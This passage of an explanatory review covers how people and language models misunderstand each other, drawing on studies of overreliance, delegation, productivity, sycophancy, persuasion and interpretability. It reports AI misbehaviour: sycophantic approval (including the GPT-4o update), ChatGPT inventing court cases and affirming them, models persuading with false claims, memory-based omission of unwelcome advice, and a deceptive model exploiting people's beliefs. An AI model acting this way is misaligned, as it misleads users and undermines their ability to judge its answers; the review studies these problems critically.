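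It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether someone stopped writing because the answer was useless or because it was good enough. Potts and Sudhof did not ask the users, but had language models label the conversations. When the models had only the transcript, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway just 49 per cent of the time. Their agreement rose to 91 per cent when they worked from the reports instead, but both were then reading the same short summary, so the higher agreement does not prove that the labels are right.

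People seem to object more when they can check the result. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a programmer can run the code and see an error message. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, where no similar test shows that a poem has missed the intended mood. The person who asked for it may decide that the request was too vague or that the poem is good enough.

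Newer models appear to fail much less often. When Potts and Sudhof gave the 2,000 old requests to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the share of failures fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Some of this improvement may reflect the use of Opus as the judge. Opus was much more capable than the models in the old conversations, which helped it find their mistakes, but it may overlook mistakes in its own answers or those of equally capable models.

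Potts and Sudhof also report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. We can learn little about people from this result, because each test paired one old request with one new answer and no user was there to object. Finding out whether people now notice more of a model's mistakes would require newer conversations with real users.

### Feeling understood and working well together

If misunderstandings persist because each side has a poor picture of the other, a system that keeps track of its partner's intentions might prevent some of them. Yin and colleagues cited an experiment against this idea, *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It measured the team's results separately from whether people felt the agent understood them.

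The researchers used a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI agent prepare burgers against the clock. They earn 15 to 25 points for each burger and lose 10 for a missed or wrong order. The kitchen is narrow enough for them to get in each other's way. Each can see the other's movements but can't always tell from a single action which burger the other is making, because the burgers share ingredients.

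Each participant played three games with each of two agents, both of which used GPT-4o mini. Only one agent had a theory-of-mind module. At regular intervals, the module wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and suggested how the agent should adapt. Zhang and colleagues didn't tell participants how the agents differed. They also divided participants into four groups according to who could send messages. People sent theirs by clicking on one of 11 ready-made phrases.

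The analysis covered 68 participants and used each person's best score with each agent. The averages were:

| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores, but people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also said they understood the agent very slightly better. Many explained that they felt understood when the agent's work complemented theirs instead of repeating it, so the feeling may have had some basis in the agent's behaviour. Feeling understood is still a poor substitute for checking the result. If Maria feels that her assistant understands her, she has less reason to ask which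 meeting it moved.

The module may have been too weak to raise the scores. Before the main experiment, the researchers paired each agent with a simple computer-controlled cook. The agent with the module averaged 136 points, and the agent without it averaged 115.5. The researchers describe this as a significant improvement, but each agent played only ten games and the scores varied widely. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The main experiment tested only one module, built on a small model from 2024, and a better one might help more.

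Messages didn't help the teams either. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, and they said writing distracted them from cooking. Many also found it hard to pay attention to the agent's messages and preferred to watch what it was doing.

This doesn't mean that a chatbot should ask fewer questions. In the kitchen, a cook who sees the agent carrying lettuce knows something about its plans without a message, and sending one takes time away from making burgers. But Maria can't watch her assistant open the calendar, so unless it tells her which meeting it has moved, or she checks, she won't find out before Friday.

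## How wrong beliefs lead to misplaced trust and misuse

Whether Maria checks which meeting the assistant moved depends largely on how often she thinks it makes mistakes. She won't check if she trusts it too much, and if she trusts it too little, she will keep moving meetings by hand even though the assistant would usually move them correctly.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these two errors in *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of how people work with systems such as autopilots and alarms. *Misuse* is relying on a system too much, such as when a pilot stops watching the instruments because the autopilot is on. *Disuse* is relying on it too little, such as when an operator switches off an alarm after too many false ones. Misuse in this sense is a mistake about the machine, not a harmful use of it, such as having a language model write a scam email.

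### When it pays to check an answer

Suppose an unnoticed error costs a bookkeeper 90 dollars, and a check that catches every error takes 4 dollars' worth of her time. If her language model is right with probability p, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is

expected loss = (1 − p) · 90

She should check when this is more than 4 dollars, which means when p is below 1 − 4/90, or about 95.6 per cent.

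She may have seen the model do difficult calculations and assumed, by human projection, that it wouldn't make mistakes on easy ones. If she believes it is right 97 per cent of the time, she expects to lose 2.70 dollars per unchecked answer, less than the 4 dollars a check costs, so she doesn't check. If it is really right 90 per cent of the time, she loses an average of 9 dollars per unchecked answer, 5 dollars more than a check would have cost.

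| Believed accuracy | True accuracy | What she does | Avoidable cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 90% | Doesn't check | $5.00 |
| 90% | 97% | Checks | $1.30 |
| 80% | 90% | Checks | $0 |

In the last row her belief is further from the truth than in the other two, but it does her no harm because she would be right to check anyway. So we can't tell from the calibration gap alone how much harm overconfidence does. That also depends on how serious the errors are and how much effort checking takes.

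The bookkeeper could save more if she knew which answers were more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of them are 99 per cent likely to be right and the other half 81 per cent, which still averages 90 per cent. Checking only the less reliable half would cost her an average of 2.45 dollars per answer, including the cost of errors in the half she doesn't check, compared with 4 dollars for checking everything. But participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

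Real checks also miss some errors. If her check caught only 40 per cent of them, it would save an average of 3.60 dollars per answer when the model is 90 per cent accurate, which is less than the check costs. She would then be right not to check, even if she knew exactly how often the model is wrong.

### Delegating work to an AI system

A worker who can't check well might do the task herself instead. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Let p_a be the chance that the AI system gets a task right, p_w the chance that the worker does, and φ the share of the system's errors that she catches. When she delegates the task, the chance that it ends well is

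p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ · p_w

The second part covers cases where the system fails, the worker notices, and she then does the task correctly herself. In the paper's main example, the system is right 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. If she catches 80 per cent of its errors, delegated tasks succeed 86 per cent of the time, which is better than either could do alone. If she catches none, they succeed 65 per cent of the time.

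The worker and her employer don't value success equally. In the example, a success is worth 8 points to her and a failure costs her 6, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. She bears the whole cost of her effort, and the employer counts only 30 per cent of it. Take a worker who can't spot the system's errors and for whom doing the task costs 2 points of effort. The paper's formulas give these payoffs:

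| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| She does the task herself | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| She delegates it without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The paper's main result is that people can rely on AI more than is good for the organisation without having any wrong beliefs about it. An employee can know exactly how good the system is and still delegate to it when doing so leaves her employer worse off.

Wrong beliefs change who delegates. Huang and colleagues kept the system's true accuracy at 65 per cent and considered workers who thought it was 70 or 60. For workers who can't check, the formulas imply the following:

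| Believed accuracy | She delegates if doing the task herself costs more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 points |
| 65% (correct) | 1.4 points |
| 70% | 0.7 points |

Overestimating the system leads some people to delegate tasks they should do themselves, and it widens the range of workers who become less valuable to their employer. If a worker who is good at spotting errors underestimates the system, she misses a chance to do better work. But if the worker in the earlier example underestimates it, she does the task herself, and her employer gets 6.9 points instead of 4.9. Correcting someone's low opinion of a language model can therefore make the work worse, unless that person can also check the answers.

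A real improvement in the system can have the same effect. If its accuracy rises from 65 to 70 per cent, a worker for whom the task takes 1 point of effort switches from doing it herself to delegating it without checking the output, which lowers her employer's payoff from 7.2 to 6.2.

These results depend on the formula's assumptions, including the generous one that a worker's checking can only help. In practice, people also reject right answers or leave out facts the system needs. This happened in an Oxford trial, where people who consulted language models about medical cases identified the condition far less often than the models did alone.

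To show how real data would fit the model, Huang and colleagues used records of a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI system on its own matched them in 14. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that the help lowered accuracy, but faster, slightly less accurate work is what the model predicts for someone who rarely catches the system's errors.

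### Using a chatbot for small tasks

For a very small task, asking a language model may take longer than doing the work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (May 2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues gave American adults tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and people could finish either version in less than five minutes without help.

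In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot below the answer box that they could use or ignore. A separate group, asked only how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33 per cent of them, but the people who did the tasks used it for 47 per cent. For the easier versions, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. Hardly anyone said they would want AI to work out 27 + 56 or to name the colour that white and black make, yet at least a fifth of the people who got these tasks used the chatbot.

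Participants who used the chatbot were not significantly faster than those who worked alone, and they reported slightly more mental effort. But participants chose when to use the chatbot, and some may have turned to it because they were finding the task hard, so this comparison doesn't show how the chatbot affected their speed or effort.

The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,001 people to work with or without AI. Those with AI finished 7.5 seconds sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. People who only made predictions had expected AI to save 55.7 seconds and the help of a highly intelligent person to save only about 11. On the easier versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower. They spent more time writing or pasting their requests than reading the replies.

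AI made the tasks in this study feel easier, reducing mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, though people had predicted a reduction of 0.90. Someone who uses a chatbot to avoid a tedious sum may therefore get what she wants, even if she wrongly thinks it saves her time.

The gap between 33 and 47 per cent is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because nobody predicted their own behaviour and then had it measured. The first figure comes from asking people what they would prefer, not what they expected to do. In the experiment, the chatbot was also right in front of participants, and Yu and colleagues counted anyone who messaged it, including people who were only curious or wanted to confirm an answer they already had.

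A little experience with AI didn't correct people's beliefs. In a third study with 592 people, those who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5 per cent of the easy tasks that followed, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7 per cent. Those who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The researchers measured these effects only minutes later, so they may reflect a brief habit.

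### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well professional programmers judge their own speed. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI tools for it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and versions of Claude from that time.

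Becker and colleagues measured the change in completion time as

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The last column below applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
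| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI and still believed, after months of work, that it had made them faster. There were so few of them that the data are compatible with a slowdown of anything from 2 to 39 per cent, but even 2 per cent would contradict their belief. They may have thought they were faster because the work felt easier. The trial didn't test this, but in the study by Yu and colleagues, AI clearly reduced people's effort while hardly changing how long they took.

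AI may no longer slow programmers down. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for later tools or for people who know their projects less well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that those ten took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results are also compatible with AI having no effect.

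METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off.

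Researchers can instead ask people how much AI helps them, but the first trial is a reason to be careful with the answers. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the value of their work as well as their speed. The two can differ when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken her days, but that she wouldn't have made without AI. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, the workers estimated the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times.

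Staff at Anthropic have given much higher estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report from November 2026, in which employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. One person can work much faster without the whole company doing so, so the difference between 12 and 2 doesn't measure how wrong the employees were.

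### Court filings with invented cases

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents for a client suing the airline Avianca. Several of the cases in his filing didn't exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered yes. He later told the court he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. A judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

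Schwartz's mental model explains both mistakes. A search engine can return an irrelevant case, but it doesn't normally make one up, so he had no reason to look for invented cases. He also checked the case with the system that had invented it, which in the delegation model is effort spent on a check that catches almost nothing. Looking for the case in a legal database would have taken a few minutes.

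Such filings have continued despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and by spring 2026 it had passed 1,000 cases worldwide. Many involve people without a lawyer, who have less access to legal databases and less practice in using them. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it contains only the filings that a court or an opponent caught, and nobody knows how many correct filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period. It is also a poor guide to subtler errors, such as a real case that a filing misdescribes, because finding those takes longer than checking whether a case exists.

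### Trust in emotional support

A lawyer can check a chatbot's answer by looking up the case it cites, but someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister has no comparable way to check. She may judge the answer by how it makes her feel, or by whether the chatbot seems to know her.

For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used products such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, the participants wrote a diary entry after each such conversation, and many also shared the conversation. The researchers then interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience, such as getting a reply at once and at any hour. They also worried less about privacy and being judged than they did with people.

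Participants came to trust a chatbot more as its replies used more of what they had said about themselves. They also trusted it because they felt in control of the conversation, and many had a fairly detailed idea of how it worked. But Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots used much the same personal, positive and persuasive language across participants. This language seemed to build trust and make people less likely to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine trained to converse like a person.

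Familiarity is not evidence that the advice is good, and the chatbot has only one side's account of the quarrel with the sister. The study did not test whether the participants' trust was justified or whether the conversations helped them. All the participants were already frequent users, and the researchers excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so people at greater risk may have different experiences.

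Volpato and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cathy Fang and colleagues, in which participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer than required reported less contact with other people and more emotional dependence on the chatbot. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so loneliness may have been a cause of the longer conversations as well as a result.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

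People may also fail to notice how accurately a language model infers what they are like, as several participants in Chen and colleagues' dashboard study discovered. One danger is that the model will use what it has inferred to tailor its answers to please them.

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Nobody needs to program it in. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will choose. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

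P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then adjust the language model to write replies that score higher. If raters tend to choose replies that agree, those replies score higher, and the model learns to agree.

Suppose someone's business plan has a flaw. One reply points it out, while the other praises the plan. Raters who notice the flaw choose the honest reply, but of those who miss it, 70 per cent choose the praise. If a share s of the raters notices the flaw, the honest reply wins this share of comparisons:

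s + 0.3 · (1 − s)

With these invented figures, raters prefer the honest reply 72 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of them notice the flaw, but only 44 per cent of the time when 20 per cent notice. Training favours praise over honesty when fewer than about 29 per cent notice. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where people find it hardest to see that an answer is wrong, which is also where they most need an honest answer.

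Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined real preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and reported that raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. The raters also valued truthfulness, so their approval doesn't always push a model towards flattery.

Giving users' approval too much weight in training can make a model sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising absurd business ideas and encouraging people who described dangerous decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check.

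OpenAI's usual tests had missed the update's sycophancy. The update did well in automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial measured whether people liked the model, so it couldn't detect a fault that people like. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Later work suggests that this was an extreme case of a common tendency. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), compared 11 language models with people who answered similar requests for advice. The models approved of what the user had done about 50 per cent more often, including when it involved deception or harm to others. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were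 right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers higher and trusted it more than people who used a less sycophantic model did.

That last result matters most for how people judge a language model. The woman who asks about her sister sees only the answer to her own account. If her sister asked the same chatbot, it might side with the sister too, but neither would see the other's conversation, so the woman can't tell from her own whether the chatbot is being sycophantic or honestly agrees with her.

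### Whether AI can out-persuade people

A sycophantic model leaves people's opinions unchanged or strengthens them, but a model can also try to change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or a language model, such as Claude Opus 4.1, that the researchers had told to persuade with information. Participants didn't learn which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a language model about a non-political topic.

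The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for preparation time and could win 1,000 pounds, so they had good reasons to try hard. They also tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | Language models' lead (points) |
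|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, the canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

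Hackenburg and colleagues found more evidence that the models won by writing more and faster than by choosing the argument most likely to work on each person. The models wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of claims that a fact-checker could test from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups of persuaders who made more such claims generally changed people's minds more.

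The limit changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more claims from that of longer or faster messages. Participants also felt less understood when the model wrote short, slow messages, but this rating fell only about half as much as their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. This is partly because people have little time to check claims. A reader who meets 37 claims in 14 minutes has at most about 23 seconds to check each one, so she may know that some are probably wrong but be unable to find out which.

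Most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, most of them about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the shift produced by the models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is compatible with no remaining shift. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. One conversation thus seems to do little lasting harm or good, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the experiments didn't test the effect of repeated persuasion.

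The experiments also differ from ordinary use, because the researchers told the models to persuade, whereas people usually ask a chatbot for help. And the human debaters were strangers to the participants, so a friend or a family doctor might do better against a language model than they did.

### The case for and against personalisation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results on how much personalisation makes a language model more persuasive. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages an AI system had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In large experiments from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation and much larger ones from the amount of factual information. A company that wanted to influence voters might therefore gain more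 from a model that supplies many facts than from a detailed profile of each voter.

Personalisation also has clear benefits, as in the example of the two people who asked about ramipril. Participants in Volpato and colleagues' study gave personalised advice as one of their main reasons for using a chatbot. Persuasion can be useful too. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a language model that answered people's own arguments reduced their belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Their later work showed that a model can also talk people into such beliefs.

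The strongest evidence of a risk concerns sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared how models answered with and without them. Models tended to agree with people more when they had the conversations, and profiles saved in memory produced the largest increases. Models also moved towards a person's political views, but only when they could infer those views from the conversations, so a more accurate picture of the person made these answers worse.

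A chatbot's memory can therefore mislead the person it helps. Suppose the woman with kidney disease has told a chatbot about her illness, and has complained more than once that everyone keeps sending her to the doctor. When she asks about a painkiller, the chatbot remembers the disease and warns her against ibuprofen. But it may also leave out the advice to see a doctor, because it has picked up that she dislikes hearing it. She will probably trust the chatbot more because it remembered her kidneys, and she can't tell that it left anything out.

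## Methods for improving understanding on both sides

The woman with kidney disease might have got the missing advice if she had known that a chatbot with a memory may leave out things it predicts she will dislike. She could then have asked again with the memory switched off. The chatbot could also have asked whether she wanted to know when to see a doctor. Some methods for preventing such misunderstandings improve the person's mental model, and others improve the language model's user model. Researchers have tested several of these methods in experiments, but some of the most ambitious are still proposals.

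### Training people to use AI

Training doesn't always help people judge an AI system. In the 2023 experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training in using it well. One task was a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 per cent reached the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those with only GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those also given training. With roughly 130 people in each group, the gap between 70 and 60 could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the training helped. The training dealt mainly with getting good answers out of the model, so it may have made people more confident without teaching them to spot mistakes.

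Hussein Mozannar and colleagues instead taught people where a system fails, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI system too much or too little, and a language model described each group. For a system that finds traffic lights in blurred photographs, a rule might be to ignore it on motorways at night. People then practised on examples and got feedback.

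This training made people about 5 per cent more accurate with the traffic-light system. It didn't help them answer exam-style questions with ChatGPT, possibly because ChatGPT's explanations already gave them some idea of when to trust it. A language model's failures may also be harder to learn to recognise than those of a detector that does one job, which can have just a few kinds of failure. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, and its weak spots may change with the next version.

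### Thinking before accepting an answer

People who know that a system makes mistakes may still accept its answers out of habit. *Cognitive forcing* means adding a step to an interface so that people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal would have fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested answers, some of them wrong.

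In one experiment, some participants had to make their own choice before they saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change it. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click a button to see it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when a suggestion appeared at once with an explanation or a statement of confidence. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

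A company that judges its product by users' ratings would therefore have a reason to remove the most effective designs. These designs can also take up time. A 30-second wait before each of 40 answers a day would add up to 20 minutes, which is reasonable for questions about drug doses but not for questions about synonyms. Thinking longer helps only people who know enough to judge the answer, and few participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did. Wording that matches a model's confidence and a less humanlike presentation demand less of users because neither adds a step.

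### Language models that teach people about themselves

Researchers usually study a language model by inspecting its network, for example with linear probes. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different approach, *agentic interpretability*, in which the model helps people understand it. The model holds a conversation over several turns, offers explanations without waiting for the right question, and keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands.

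Suppose a teacher wants to know what a language model counts as a good essay before she lets it mark homework. She thinks it rewards clear arguments, but it actually prefers flowery language. The model could ask her to guess its marks for a few essays, notice where she goes wrong and show her pairs of essays that differ only in style. To test what she has learned, researchers could give her new essays and compare her predictions with the marks the model gives:

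understanding = share of new cases in which predicted mark = actual mark

Kim and colleagues suggest this kind of test but don't report one. Their paper is a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical.

Learning from a deceptive model would be dangerous, because knowing what people believe about it would help it mislead them. Kim and colleagues accept this and recommend inspecting the network when safety is at stake, but they argue that people should learn what they can from models while most are still cooperative. They also suggest combining the two approaches by having researchers change something inside the network during the conversation and ask the model to explain the effect. A false explanation might then conflict with what the researchers know they changed.

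Even a cooperative model may leave things out, since a conversation covers only what the person asks about or the model raises. In their proposal, Kim and colleagues accept incomplete explanations so that people can follow them. People will also have different conversations, which makes it hard to compare what they have learned. The researchers suggest ending each conversation with a written report that others can check.

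The method is hard to evaluate for the same reason. A person's answers shape the lesson, so researchers can't give everyone the same one. The suggested solution is to use language models to simulate pupils during development, then test whether real people do better at some task. But simulated pupils could make a method look better than it is. Real pupils give up or change the subject, and the simulated users in the experiment by Laban and colleagues never did.

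A model may also not know why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that the person and the model work through hypothetical cases together to find out. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the leading models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones did. The teacher should therefore learn from marks the model has actually given, because its description of its own preferences could be wrong even if it is fluent and tailored to her.

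### Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

There is some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar ideas from a machine. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas.

The researchers represented each idea as a direction in the network's activations, much as a linear probe represents a trait. AlphaZero explores many lines of play before moving, and the researchers looked for directions that distinguished the line it chose from worse ones. They kept each direction simple by setting as many of its numbers as possible to zero. They then selected directions that another AI system could learn from examples and that captured something present in AlphaZero's games but missing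 from human ones.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in the same positions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
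| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to tempt Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the lesson and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

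Together, the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 46 per cent afterwards. This is encouraging, but all four went through the same steps, so easier puzzles in the last round could explain part of the gain. The grandmasters may also have learned more than their scores show, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same idea.

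The lesson involved no conversation, so the experiment doesn't test agentic interpretability. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk, find out what a player already understands and choose puzzles just beyond that level. Most chatbot users are also much further from the chatbot's abilities than these grandmasters were from AlphaZero's.

### New words for a model's concepts

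The grandmasters could discuss AlphaZero's ideas in ordinary chess terms. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words won't always be enough, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They propose inventing words for a machine's concepts and for human concepts that people want to teach it. A useful word would be general enough to reuse but precise enough to be informative.

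Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the word were "zib" and stood for one-sentence answers, they would train the model on 2,100 examples in which a question ended with "Give me a zib answer" and a one-sentence answer followed, until the model produced such answers itself.

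They then asked the model what the word meant. To check its description, they put the description in place of the word in new requests and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

The table shows how much of the gap was closed by the new word, by a long description, and by the best single synonym the model offered. A second model, Gemini, compiled the long description from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

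| Meaning of the new word | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven meanings | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for most meanings, and the long descriptions did nearly as well on average. But a description can change the model's behaviour without telling people much. One synonym the model gave for its new word for one-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so Hewitt and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym.

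The description of the wrong-answer word has a similar problem. It was an instruction to be unhelpful or slightly confused and to answer with random words or characters. The description produced more wrong answers than the new word itself, but a person reading it would expect gibberish, and the word may also have produced plausible mistakes. The experiment measured whether descriptions worked on models. To find out whether they help people, researchers would have to ask people to use the descriptions to predict the model's answers.

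The method can also capture concepts that have no ordinary name. One new word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. Gemma gave such answers 67 per cent of the time when it had learned the word, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put five examples in the request. For now, though, people can use the new words but the model can't write them.

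### Training a model to ask useful questions

The most direct way for a language model to improve its user model is to ask. Ordinary training on people's preferences discourages this when it scores one reply at a time, because a complete answer tends to look more helpful than a question. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu and colleagues scored replies by how the rest of the conversation might go. For each possible reply, a second language model played the user for the next few turns. The training then favoured replies with a high average score over these simulated conversations:

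score = task result + rating for interactivity − penalty for length

Suppose Maria's assistant doesn't know which of two meetings to move. It earns 1 point for a correct result and loses 0.1 points for each question it asks. If both meetings are equally likely, guessing earns 0.5 points on average and asking earns 0.9. If the assistant is already 95 per cent sure, guessing earns 0.95 on average, so it should go ahead without asking. A good score for the whole conversation therefore rewards a question only when the expected gain is larger than the points lost by asking.

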